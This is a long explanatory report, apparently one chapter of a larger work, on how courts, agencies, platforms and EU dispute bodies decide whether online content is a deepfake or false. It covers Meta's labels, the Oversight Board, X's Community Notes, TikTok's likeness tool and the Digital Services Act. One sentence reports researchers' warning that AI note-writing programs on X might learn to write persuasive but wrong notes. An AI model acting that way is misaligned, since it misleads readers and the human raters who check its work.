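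Minnesota can still argue that a deepfake differs from a false opinion because it attributes words to a real person without permission. In California, the Electronic Privacy Information Center compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonation and the misuse of a person's likeness, but conceded that AB 2839 went further. Minnesota's law is closer to those laws because it requires that the person did not consent, though it also requires no proof that anybody was deceived.

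### A board that never ruled

In April 2022 the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board, led by Nina Jankowicz, a researcher on Russian disinformation. It described the board as an internal group to coordinate the department's work on subjects such as Russian propaganda and false claims by people smugglers. The board had no power to rule on posts or order their removal. But the department explained this poorly in its announcement, and Republican politicians compared the board to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

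The department paused the board after three weeks, and Jankowicz resigned. An advisory panel concluded in July that the department did not need the board, and the secretary abolished it in August. Records that Republican senators published in June showed that officials had planned to discuss cooperation with Twitter, so critics had some reason to ask how far the board's work would reach. The board issued no findings, and its fate shows how little public trust an American agency can expect when it appears to be judging truth, even if it has no legal powers.

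### Pressure on platforms

Officials can also influence what stays online without publishing a finding. During the pandemic, White House staff pressed Facebook and other companies to act against posts about vaccines, and federal agencies flagged posts about elections. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued, and a federal judge in Louisiana restricted such contacts in July 2023. An appeals court narrowed the order.

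In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court threw out the order 6–3 because none of the challengers had standing. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate content and had begun restricting some of these posts before the officials intervened. The challengers could not link particular removals to particular officials, or show that this was likely to happen to them again. Justice Alito, in dissent, thought one of the users had proved her case and that the officials had coerced Facebook.

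The majority in *Murthy* did not decide whether the officials had acted lawfully or when persuasion becomes coercion. A month earlier, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the court had unanimously confirmed that officials may not use threats to make private companies suppress speech. *Murthy* makes that rule hard for an ordinary user to enforce, because the user seldom knows what an official said to the platform. Users face the same difficulty with notices sent through India's Sahyog portal, although those at least have a formal legal basis.

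### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, immediately made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, with up to two years in prison if the person shown is an adult and three if a child. It covers real images and AI-generated ones that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real ones. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a required removal procedure.

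A person who appears in such an image sends the platform a signed request that identifies the item and states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The platform must remove the item within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. If it fails, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

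This design avoids the two findings that cause problems elsewhere. A platform does not have to decide whether an image is synthetic, because the duty applies either way. It also does not have to decide whether the image conveys a falsehood, because the image is unlawful even if it is captioned as fake. Section 230 is not the obstacle it was for California, because Congress can amend its own immunity law.

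The platform must assess consent, which it usually cannot verify. It has an incentive to remove images, since the Act protects platforms that take down lawful material in good faith but penalises them for leaving unlawful material up. The Act gives the person who posted the image no right to reply and sets no specific penalty for a false request. Its criminal provisions exclude matters of public concern, but its removal procedure does not. A signed request from a stranger could therefore lead a platform to remove a lawful image posted by an adult performer or a news site, or a crude political satire.

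Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. The law's subject matter limits the risk of such use, since a platform can see at a glance that an ordinary video of a politician is not an intimate image. Selective enforcement is harder to rule out, because the FTC chooses which platforms to pursue and the president dismissed both of its Democratic commissioners in March 2025.

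The removal duty had been in force for six and a half months by early December 2026. The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, refuse or wrongly grant, so no error rate is available for this period. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether the removal procedure is constitutional.

A related dispute in Minnesota concerns the tools that make such images. The state banned AI "nudification" in May 2026, with only one legislator voting against. Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), a judge twice refused to suspend the ban, reasoning in the second ruling that a company really facing irreparable harm would have sued sooner. As with Franson's challenge to the election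 law, the challenger's delay kept the ban in force.

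## Platforms as judges: Meta, X and TikTok

Social media companies judge content to be AI-generated far more often than any state body does. In 29 days of October 2024, users saw AI labels on more than 360 million items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025). By comparison, South Korea's election commission made about 10,000 deletion requests during the whole 2026 campaign. Meta relies mostly on posters to declare AI content and on data that AI tools leave in files. X leaves much of the work to its users, and TikTok now lets politicians look for fakes of themselves.

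### How Meta labels a post

Meta requires users to declare realistic AI material they post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and it labels those posts "AI info". Its systems also read the signals that many AI tools write into files. If a signal shows that AI created an item, the label appears on the post. If AI only modified the item, users have to open a menu to find out, according to Meta's help pages.

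Someone determined to deceive can defeat both methods by not declaring the use of AI and stripping the metadata. Fake video was even easier to pass off as real because Meta could automatically label only still images, according to *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation. A fake video got a label only if the poster admitted using AI or Meta's staff intervened.

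Staff can choose between two stronger labels:

| Label | What it requires | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| AI info | The poster's declaration or an AI signal in the file | Automated systems |
| High Risk | Reliable signs of digital creation or alteration, and a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter | Meta's policy staff |
| High Risk AI | The same, plus reliable signs that AI was involved | Meta's policy staff |

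An "AI info" label requires only a decision that the content is synthetic, while the stronger labels also require a judgement about whether it deceives. Staff may decide that an item is synthetic based on news reports or on fact-checkers who cite technical evidence, such as a detector's result or a forensic expert's opinion. The stronger labels do not reduce a post's reach, though people who try to reshare it may see a warning.

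Under its *Misinformation* policy, Meta removes falsehoods that could contribute to physical harm or interfere with voting, including false claims about whether a candidate is running. It does not remove posts merely because they are synthetic or false. The Irish deepfake showing Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the presidential race would break the rule on candidacy claims.

On 2 December 2026 Meta extended its AI disclosure requirement to realistic images. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Dupré, 2026) reports that obviously unreal or minimally edited posts are exempt. Meta limits the reach of undeclared items it detects and notifies the poster. It stops recommending accounts that keep breaking the rule to new users. Accounts built around an AI-generated person already had to carry a separate label or lose recommendations, according to MediaPost's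 *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*.

A poster can recover the lost reach by declaring the item AI-generated or by asking for a review. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that Instagram concedes its systems "may not always get this right". If Meta wrongly flagged a photographer's genuine picture of a bombed street, falsely declaring it AI-generated might restore its reach sooner than a review would. The rule could therefore push people to label authentic pictures as synthetic, and an army accused of the bombing could cite the photographer's own declaration.

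### Why "Made with AI" became "AI info"

Meta began labelling posts "Made with AI" in May 2024, but changed the label to "AI Info" after photographers found it on real pictures. Some Photoshop tools triggered the original label even when 99% or more of the final image was untouched, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024). Meta had correctly detected that AI was used in the editing, but the label implied that AI had made the whole picture.

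Meta changed its label's wording to "AI info" on 1 July 2024. *Our Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content and Manipulated Media* (Bickert, 2024) explains that in September Meta moved the label into the post's menu when AI had only modified the content. This spared photographers a prominent label, but a small edit can reverse a picture's meaning. The war photograph in which NewsGuard swapped the flags would have carried its label in the menu, where few people would look.

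Meta's figures for October 2024 suggest that hardly anyone on Facebook sought the details behind an AI label. Facebook displayed AI labels 380 billion times, and users clicked on them or took some other action 26 million times, or about once in 15,000 views. Users can read a visible label without clicking, so this doesn't mean they ignored the labels.

### Who controls the Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about individual posts. GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Investigating Altered Video of Biden on Facebook* (2023) describes the Board as funded by Meta but run independently. The money passes through a trust, to which Meta committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta therefore cannot withhold a member's pay after a ruling it dislikes, though the Board will eventually need more money from Meta. Meta also picked the first co-chairs,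 who helped choose the other members.

Users can appeal to the Board after exhausting Meta's own appeals, whether Meta removed their post or refused to remove somebody else's. Meta can also refer cases. The Board chooses which cases to hear, and most appeals never get a ruling. A panel of five members prepares each decision, and a majority of the full Board must approve it.

Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. The Board's policy recommendations are not binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days. The Board has no power over X or TikTok.

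### The altered Biden video

The Board's first major ruling on manipulated video concerned an edit made without AI. In October 2022 President Biden placed an "I Voted" sticker above his adult granddaughter's chest, as she had asked, and kissed her cheek. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second video that looped the moment of contact so that he seemed to be groping her, and called him a paedophile in the caption. Another user reported it. Meta closed the report automatically, and a human reviewer later left the post up.

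The Board agreed with Meta on 5 February 2024, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Oversight Board Case of Altered Video of President Biden* (2024). The rule at the time banned only AI-made videos in which people appeared to say words they had not said. This video showed an action, and nobody had used AI to make it. The Board also thought the looping was too obvious to mislead an average user.

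But the Oversight Board called the rule incoherent, because it depended on how someone had made an item instead of on the harm the item might do. It asked Meta to do the following:

- Cover audio as well as video, and actions as well as words, whatever the method of editing.
- State which harms the rule should prevent, such as interference with voting.
- Label misleading items instead of removing them, unless they break another rule, and put the label on every identical copy.

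Meta accepted all three, according to the Oversight Board's *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*, and in July 2024 it stopped removing posts solely because someone had manipulated them. The change reduces the harm from Meta's errors, because wrongly labeling an authentic video does less damage than wrongly removing it, but it also leaves real deepfakes up.

Čejková (2026), in *Meta’s Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*, argues that labelling leaves verification to each user. Her example is a Czech deepfake of a television news report that announced a cardiologist's murder and promoted a miracle cure. Fact-checkers flagged it and the post eventually came down, probably because Meta does remove dangerous health claims. The account that posted it was soon active again.

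### The fake destruction in Haifa

On 15 June 2025, two days into a 12-day war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers that called itself a news source posted a video of wrecked buildings with the words "Live now" and the name of Haifa, an Israeli city. The poster was in the Philippines. The post received more than 700,000 views. The news agency AFP identified a nearly identical TikTok video as AI-generated.

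Six users reported the post, but Meta's systems did not send it to a human reviewer. Software passed it to outside fact-checkers on the day it appeared, but they never examined it because Meta sends them more items than they can check. One of the users appealed to the Board, which took the case in November. Meta's policy staff considered a High Risk AI label only after that, and decided that too much time had passed for one to be useful.

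In its decision of 10 March 2026, the Board ruled that Meta should have applied the label. It did not need an advanced detector to reach that view, citing AFP's finding, the unrealistic white birds flying through the scene, and the fact that the page was posing as a news outlet. It agreed with Meta that the video should not have been removed, because a fake of destruction in Haifa was unlikely to cause violence there. Some members also wanted high-risk labels to reduce a post's reach.

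The binding part of the ruling changed nothing on Facebook. The Board had asked Meta about the people behind the page, and Meta had then disabled three accounts for breaches such as misrepresenting their identity and abusing engagement. That deleted the page and the video with it. The case took almost nine months from post to ruling, and the war had ended after the first nine days. Its value therefore depends on the recommendations, which Meta answered on 8 May. Mansour, in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, gives the replies as a co-chair of the Board:

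| What the Board asked for | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| A separate set of rules for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Review of dangerous falsehoods without waiting for outside partners | Says it already does this |
| Provenance records that users can see | Partly implemented |
| Better detectors for images, audio and video | Partly implemented |
| Provenance data and invisible watermarks on Meta's own AI output | Partly implemented |
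| Much more frequent use of high-risk labels | Assessing whether it is feasible |
| A public explanation of penalties for not declaring AI use | Assessing whether it is feasible |

Meta's December announcement partly meets the last request, because it tells posters what they will lose. Mansour says that Meta has implemented 75% of the Board's recommendations since 2021, counting partial changes the same as complete ones. Mansour adds that a few recommendations have been under assessment for more than two years.

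The Board can also order Meta to remove content. In June 2026 it overturned Meta's decision to leave a sexualised deepfake on Instagram and called such impersonations "non-consensual by default", according to MLex's *Meta must bolster moderation of deepfakes of non-public figures, Oversight Board says* (2026).

During the same war, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran, and forensic analysts later judged that the video was probably AI-generated. This case was harder than the Haifa video because Israel really had attacked the prison. A High Risk AI label would have been accurate about the video, but some viewers would have concluded that the attack never happened.

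### The end of fact-checking in the United States

Until 2025, Meta paid independent organisations to rate viral posts. If they rated a post "False" or "Altered", Meta put a warning over it and moved it down users' feeds. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end this programme in the United States. He said that fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. The fact-checkers replied that they had only rated posts and that Meta had decided what to do with the posts they rated.

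Meta's fact-checking programme ended in the United States in April 2025 but continues in other countries. American users can now write notes under misleading posts, and Meta shows a note if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta initially used the open-source algorithm behind X's Community Notes for this. Unlike a fact-checker's rating, a note does not reduce the post's reach.

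An American deepfake can therefore keep its full reach even after users have correctly identified it, unless Meta's own systems detect that the poster failed to declare it. The old programme was also slow, as the Haifa case shows, but it let people outside Meta limit a post's spread.

### How Community Notes works on X

X launched its system in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers propose a short note under a post, usually with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Neither X's staff nor the person who wrote the post chooses which notes appear.

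A simple majority would let the larger political camp win every dispute. X instead uses a formula that Wojcik and colleagues describe in *Birdwatch* (2022). It estimates each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software infers viewpoints, as numbers, from past ratings, so nobody has to state their politics. The last term accounts for the support a note gets from like-minded raters. The remainder is the note's helpfulness score, and in the basic version of the system, X shows a note if that score reaches about 0.4.

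In an invented example, the overall average is 0.5, every rater is equally generous, and 90 of 100 raters have a viewpoint of +0.5 while the other ten have −0.5. Note A has a helpfulness of 0.1 and a viewpoint of 0.8. The 90 raters give it 1.0 and the ten give it 0.2, for an average of 0.92. Note B has a helpfulness of 0.4 and a viewpoint of zero, so everyone gives it 0.9. Only note B appears, even though note A has the higher average.

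This makes it hard for one camp to take over the system by numbers alone. But agreement across camps suggests that both find a note persuasive, and raters do not have the original file or a forensic laboratory. They can agree quickly on a picture with an obvious flaw. But if a leaked recording damages one party, its supporters may reject even an accurate note, and the note will not appear.

### How accurate and fast the notes are

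Notes that do appear are usually right, at least on the subject researchers have checked most closely. In a 2024 study of 205 notes about Covid-19 vaccines, Allen and colleagues judged 97.5% entirely accurate. The figure may not carry over to notes about deepfakes, because volunteers can cite an extensive published literature on medical claims but not on a new deepfake.

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, examined 1.7 million Community Notes written between January 2021 and March 2025 and found that X had published fewer than 10%. Some of the rest were surely bad or unnecessary. The average wait for a published note fell from more than 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025, which is still far too long for most viral posts.

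Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues found in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) that reposts fell by about 46% after a note appeared, compared with similar posts without one. Over a post's full lifespan, the reduction was only about 12%, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

Speed matters even more for synthetic posts if they spread further than other falsehoods. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) compared AI-generated posts with other misleading posts among 91,452 that X's volunteers had flagged. The AI-generated ones tended to come from smaller accounts and were more likely to go viral. The sample leaves out fakes convincing enough that no volunteer noticed them.

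X has tried to speed up notes and reuse them. Since 2023 volunteers have been able to write a note about an image rather than a single post, and X then shows the note on other posts with the same image. This can correct thousands of copies at once, but it also means a mistaken note can discredit an authentic photograph wherever it appears.

In July 2025 X also began letting AI programs propose notes. Developers must first show that their programs write useful notes, and human raters still decide which notes appear. Li and colleagues, who set out the design in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), warn that a program might learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, and that too many drafts could overwhelm the raters. X already had too few ratings to publish most of the notes people wrote, and more drafts do not add ratings.

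A Community Note can now cost the poster money. In March 2026, during another war involving Iran, X said it would suspend people from its revenue-sharing scheme for 90 days if they posted video of armed conflict without disclosing that it was AI-generated. It planned to identify such posts from Community Notes, metadata and other signals, so volunteers who meant only to add context may supply evidence for a penalty.

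### TikTok's tool for public figures

TikTok has required labels on realistic AI images, audio and video for several years. On 20 November 2026 it announced the global launch of a "likeness detection tool", with elections due in Italy, France and Greece in 2027. Politicians and people with many followers can use it to find and report AI-generated content that uses their image without consent, according to CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). YouTube has a similar tool.

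Taiwanese candidates have to find a fake themselves and pay the police to test it before a platform must act. TikTok's tool searches for fakes, and the company judges the politician's report. This faster process would help a candidate respond to a fake announcement that they had withdrawn from an election, but it would also help a politician who wanted to get a satirical video or an authentic recording taken down. Singapore can prosecute a candidate for a false declaration, while TikTok can only reject the report or act against the politician's account.

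The person in the recording is also a poor judge of whether voters need to see it. People will rarely consent to an unflattering parody of themselves, even a clearly labelled one. If TikTok removed content whenever the subject hadn't consented, politicians could have impressions of themselves taken down.

### How often platforms miss synthetic posts

Indicator made the posts for its 2025 audit itself, so it knew they were synthetic. When it repeated the test in March 2026, every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all the images and videos from OpenAI's models, so platforms can do well when the AI company marks its output in a form they read. Instagram's lack of progress suggests that the company's new penalties for undeclared AI will miss many offenders unless Meta's detection has improved since.

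Tests of this kind do not show what users normally see. To learn that, researchers must collect other people's posts and judge which are synthetic. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), a study of search results on Instagram and TikTok, found synthetic images in about a quarter of TikTok's top 30 results. Some videos had no label even though the watermark of Veo, Google's video generator, was visible in the frame. *Drowning in AI Slop* used 10,722 posts from four platforms, 500 of them annotated by hand, and cautions that such annotation is inherently uncertain. Annotators are most likely to mistake the best fakes for real posts, so these counts are probably too low.

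Disclosure may be worse in advertising. Resemble AI, which sells detection software, scanned Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands and flagged 3,379 files, about one in 11, as AI-generated. Only two disclosed the use of AI (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). Some flags must be wrong, and if the detector misjudged 2% of authentic files, up to about 740 would be false positives. That would still leave more than 2,600 synthetic files, nearly all without disclosure.

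Platforms also remove or demote synthetic media. The EU requires large platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public database, and *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* finds that for synthetic media they report removal or demotion more often than labelling. Platforms started most of these cases themselves, without a user complaint. The database is not enough to tell whether a post lost reach because it was synthetic, since the platform may have acted on a scam or a nude image that happened to be AI-made. European users can take such decisions to certified outside bodies, but elsewhere users may never learn that their posts were demoted.

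### Money, politics and owners

Platforms earn money from attention, and convincing fakes attract it. The Haifa page was eligible for Stars, which lets viewers pay creators. Meta also sells advertising to the brands that don't declare their AI images, and its own app often fails to label the output of its AI generator. These interests can weaken labeling even if nobody suppresses a finding, because a company can spend too little on detection or leave its strongest labels to a small team that rarely sees a case.

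Saving money on reviewers has a similar effect. TikTok said in 2025 that better technology would let it cut moderation jobs. According to Dupré, Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's move to automated moderation had been a "mess". Meta disputed this. Many of the outside groups that warn Meta about dangerous posts told the Oversight Board that the company had become less responsive, partly because it had cut its own teams.

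Political pressure is harder to prove, because a company can have several reasons for the same decision. Zuckerberg ended Meta's American fact-checking 13 days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Trump had threatened him, and when a reporter asked whether the change was a response to those threats, Trump answered "Probably". Later that month Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his accounts. But Zuckerberg also had his own complaints about fact-checkers' judgement, so the timing does not establish that Trump caused the change. *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about alleged pressure from the Biden administration, showed that users can rarely prove that an official's pressure led to a particular decision.

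X has the most visible ownership problem. Elon Musk bought it in 2022 and spent more than $250 million supporting Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 elections. In February 2025, amid a dispute over the Ukrainian president's popularity, Musk wrote that governments and the traditional media were gaming Community Notes and that he was working to fix this. X publishes the code and ratings for Community Notes, so outsiders can look for a change that favours one side. They have no comparable way to inspect decisions by Meta's policy staff.

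TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is based in China, whose government has an interest in how recordings about Taiwan, Hong Kong and its own leaders are judged. In January 2026, American investors, including Oracle, took over most of TikTok's US business, including its moderation decisions. That reduces the Chinese government's potential influence over American users' posts but may increase the US government's, because Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, is an ally of Trump.

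## European Union: certified independent bodies that review platform decisions

Under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, users can challenge a platform's decision about a post through a private dispute body that a national regulator has certified as independent. The platform normally pays for the review but does not have to follow the body's decision. Article 22 gives organisations called trusted flaggers priority when they report illegal posts. A separate law, the AI Act, requires anyone who publishes a deepfake professionally to disclose it.

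### One complaint from post to result

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) reports nine certified bodies in eight member states. Users can choose any body that covers their platform, language and type of complaint. They can contest a platform's decision to remove their own post or to leave up a post they reported. The regulator checks that a body has relevant expertise and fair rules, and that its members' pay does not depend on who wins. Certification lasts up to five years, and the regulator can revoke it.

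In March 2026 the non-profit International Media Support used this procedure against TikTok, which had left up a video of a newsreader talking about Russian missile attacks on Ukraine. The poster had added an artificial voice-over and synchronised it with the presenter. The group complained to Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin that is free for users.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the Centre handles a complaint. Staff check that the complaint is within the Centre's scope and ask the platform for the post. If the platform does not send it within 30 days, staff can use the complainant's link, provided the post is still online. Once they have the content, they decide whether the platform followed its own rules. If they cannot see the content, they can rule for the user by default.

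In this case they decided that TikTok had not. The video used a trusted news source to mislead people on a matter of public importance, which broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content. The Centre told both sides its decision, but the video was still online in mid-April.

The staff considered the manipulation obvious. To identify a more skilful fake, they might have needed the original broadcast or a forensic test. The result also depended on TikTok's rules, which TikTok can change. Under Meta's milder rules, the same video might at most have received a label.

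The Centre does not accept complaints about impersonation or illegal content, which could exclude a politician whose voice someone has cloned. It takes 65 days on average to decide a case, whereas a French judge has 48 hours to rule on an election falsehood. But since March 2026 it has accepted disputes about demoted posts and warning screens. If Instagram demotes a European photographer's genuine picture as undeclared AI content, the photographer can now ask for an outside review.

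The European Commission's 2020 proposal for the DSA would have made these decisions binding. Several governments objected, some on constitutional grounds, and industry groups lobbied against the idea. The final law only requires platforms to engage with the bodies "in good faith".

### Two dispute bodies compared

User Rights, in Berlin, is the other large body with detailed figures. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, certified it in August 2024 (*DSC certifies first national dispute settlement body for online platforms*, 2024). The User Rights figures below come from Eder and colleagues, some of whom work there.

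| | Appeals Centre Europe | User Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2025 |
| Complaints received | Over 24,000 | 8,749 |
| Complaints accepted | 12,400 | 4,468 |
| Decided against the platform, all outcomes | 88% | 84.4% |
| Decided against the platform after a full review | 59% | 72.1% |
| Outcomes that platforms put into effect | No overall figure | 64.9% |

The rates of 88% and 84.4% are weak evidence of how often platforms misjudge posts. The Appeals Centre made 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions by default because the platform had not supplied the content, mostly in disputes over suspended accounts. In cases where User Rights expected a platform to supply a restricted post, it made 66% of its decisions without the necessary information, and it decided nearly all of those in the complainant's favor.

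The reversal rates after a full review are more informative, but they cover only decisions that someone contested. The rate is lower for platforms' internal appeals, where platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions users contested, according to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). The dispute bodies can also be wrong. No higher body reconciles their rulings, so two of them could reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of post.

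The overall compliance figure combines platforms with very different rates. User Rights found that the final handling of a post matched its decision in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. These rates include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform had nothing to change. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and fewer than 7% at Meta.

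The Appeals Centre knows less about whether platforms carry out its decisions, because they do not consistently report back. It sent them more than 1,000 decisions on complaints from three groups that campaign against hate speech, and knows of only a handful that were carried out.

The Appeals Centre sorts disputes by the platform policy involved and has no separate category for synthetic or manipulated media. Eder and colleagues give no separate count of these disputes for User Rights either. The closest substitute is misinformation, the category of the TikTok newsreader case, although it also includes ordinary false claims. The Centre reviewed 310 misinformation posts that platforms had left up and disagreed with the platform about 96 of them (31%), compared with 70% for hate speech. It upheld all 12 misinformation removals it reviewed. The other 214 posts weren't necessarily true, because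 platforms' rules allow many false posts.

### Whether the dispute bodies are independent

The Appeals Centre's start-up money came indirectly from Meta. Coimisiún na Meán (2025), the Irish media regulator that certified the Centre, says the Centre has no owner and received its initial funding from the Oversight Board Trust, which Meta set up. The grant was $15 million, according to Compliance Week's *Meta-backed EU appeals body facing conflicts of interest concerns*. The Centre planned to open with 25 staff and grow to 40 by mid-2025 (Law Society of Ireland's *Appeals Centre to adjudicate on social-media disputes*). Its director had previously run the Oversight Board's administration.

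Gradoni and Ortolani obtained a heavily redacted part of the regulator's file on the certification. They wrote in *Vying for the Scales* that what they could read added to their concerns.

The Centre's decisions do not suggest that it favours Meta. Across its reviews of posts that platforms had removed or left up, it overturned 1,141 of 1,877 decisions by Facebook and Instagram and 394 of 647 by TikTok, 61% in each case. The mix of complaints differs between platforms, so equal rates do not rule out bias, but a body under Meta's control would be unlikely to rule against Meta so often.

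Platforms now provide the regular income. heise online's *Digital Services Act* reported in 2025 that the Appeals Centre charged them €95 a case. User Rights is also funded by platform fees, which are capped and open to official review, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. A platform cannot withhold its fees or switch to another body after an unfavourable ruling, because the user chooses the body. This protects the bodies from the platforms better than an ordinary contract would.

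The fees create a different incentive. A dispute body earns more when it receives more complaints, so it benefits from being known for ruling in complainants' favour. This incentive is strongest with organisations that file in bulk. The three anti-hate groups accounted for more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,900 complaints that the Centre fully reviewed. Bulk complaints can expose a pattern of neglect, but a political party or a government's supporters could also use them to have many recordings of an opponent reviewed as suspected fakes.

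Platforms also have influence that does not involve money, because they hold the evidence and decide whether to comply with rulings. In its first ten months, the Appeals Centre received no content from YouTube and could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. YouTube has since agreed to share data. Meta has little need to influence these bodies because it can ignore their rulings.

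Certification gives governments some influence as well. The DSA requires dispute bodies to be independent of platforms and users but not of the state, and it lets governments set up their own. Hungary has a statutory body. Austria's belongs to RTR, a state-owned company that supports the country's media and telecoms regulators, and received 1,004 applications in twelve months (RTR's *Jahresbericht 2025*). A government that controlled its regulator could certify a friendly body or threaten a critical one. The damage would be limited, because users could go to a body in another country and the decisions are not binding.

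Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee raised the same objection about regulators in a July 2025 report. They also argued that the fees push platforms to delete posts before anyone can start a dispute. This is only partly right, because users can also dispute deletions. About 60% of the Appeals Centre's eligible complaints asked a platform to restore an account or a post, and 39% asked it to remove something.

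### Trusted flaggers

Platforms must give priority to reports of illegal content from organisations known as trusted flaggers. An organisation applies for this status to the regulator in its own country, which checks its expertise, its independence from platforms, and whether it works accurately and objectively. Public authorities can hold the status. For example, Ireland's regulator appointed the country's central bank in April 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Information Note re the decision to grant Trusted Flagger status* (2025).

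Trusted flaggers report illegal content, and a deepfake is not illegal merely because it is synthetic. A central bank acting as a trusted flagger could report a deepfake of a politician promoting a fraudulent investment. A labelled parody of the politician would normally fall outside its role, even if the politician disliked it.

The platform still decides whether to remove the post. The German reporting centre REspect! (2026) flagged 671 posts to one platform, which removed or restricted 493 of them (73.5%) in Germany and left the rest up. REspect! had no dedicated portal for its reports and had to pass a captcha test after every three. The 493 posts were not necessarily illegal, since a cautious platform may delete doubtful ones.

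Critics see that caution as the problem. Under the DSA, a platform can lose its safe harbour if it knows about illegal content and does not act, and a precise notice can give it that knowledge. A notice from an officially approved expert is harder to dismiss than one from an ordinary user, though neither is an order.

The dispute became heated in Germany in October 2024, when the Bundesnetzagentur appointed REspect! as the country's first trusted flagger. Its president, Klaus Müller, announced that platforms could now quickly remove illegal content, hate and fake news. Critics replied that much hateful or false speech is legal, and the agency changed the wording to illegal hate and illegal fake news. The new wording matched the law, but the original announcement had given people reason to think that a state agency was choosing who decides what is true.

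In December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor American opinions. They included the two leaders of HateAid, a German trusted flagger that supports victims of online abuse, and Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had overseen the DSA. The European Commission condemned the bans. It maintains that the DSA does not define what speech is illegal, that flaggers cannot remove anything, and that platforms make nearly all moderation decisions under their own terms.

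The Commission is right about flaggers' formal powers, but its answer does not address the pressure a notice creates. Posters' best protection is the right to contest a removal. If a post was removed as illegal, they would need to go to court or to a dispute body other than the Appeals Centre.

### Who decides under the AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act covers when someone must disclose that content is AI-generated. The deployer, meaning the person or organisation using the AI system, is the first to decide whether disclosure is required. A newspaper, company or campaign that publishes a deepfake must disclose that AI made or altered it. The Act's definition of a deepfake is broader than the usual one and includes realistic fakes of places, objects and events, so the AI video of destruction in Haifa would count.

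Satire and fiction need only a disclosure that does not spoil the work. AI-written text about matters of public interest also needs a disclosure, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A publisher therefore decides whether its own review was enough.

If the deployer gets it wrong, a national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules, can investigate. Anyone can complain to one. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for larger companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The authority must find that the item is synthetic and would falsely appear authentic, but it does not have to find that anybody was deceived.

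The deployer usually knows whether it used AI, so it is the obvious party to decide first, but a dishonest deployer will not disclose its use. Article 50 therefore also requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form, which can give an authority evidence that does not depend on the deployer's honesty. This duty does not apply to tools that only assist with standard editing.

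The duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The 2026 changes to the AI Act mainly postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, but they also delayed part of the marking duty. In May, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to give generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, a shorter extension than the Commission had proposed. The changes did not postpone deployers' duty to disclose deepfakes.

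A voluntary code of practice supplies technical detail that Article 50 lacks. The first draft, from December 2025, proposed that generator companies combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark and offer a way to check for the marks. For deployers, it proposed a common icon and a distinction between fully AI-generated and AI-assisted content. That distinction would help with the retouched photographs that Meta once labelled "Made with AI", but someone would still have to decide how much AI involvement counts as assistance, and the code does not create a body to settle such disputes.

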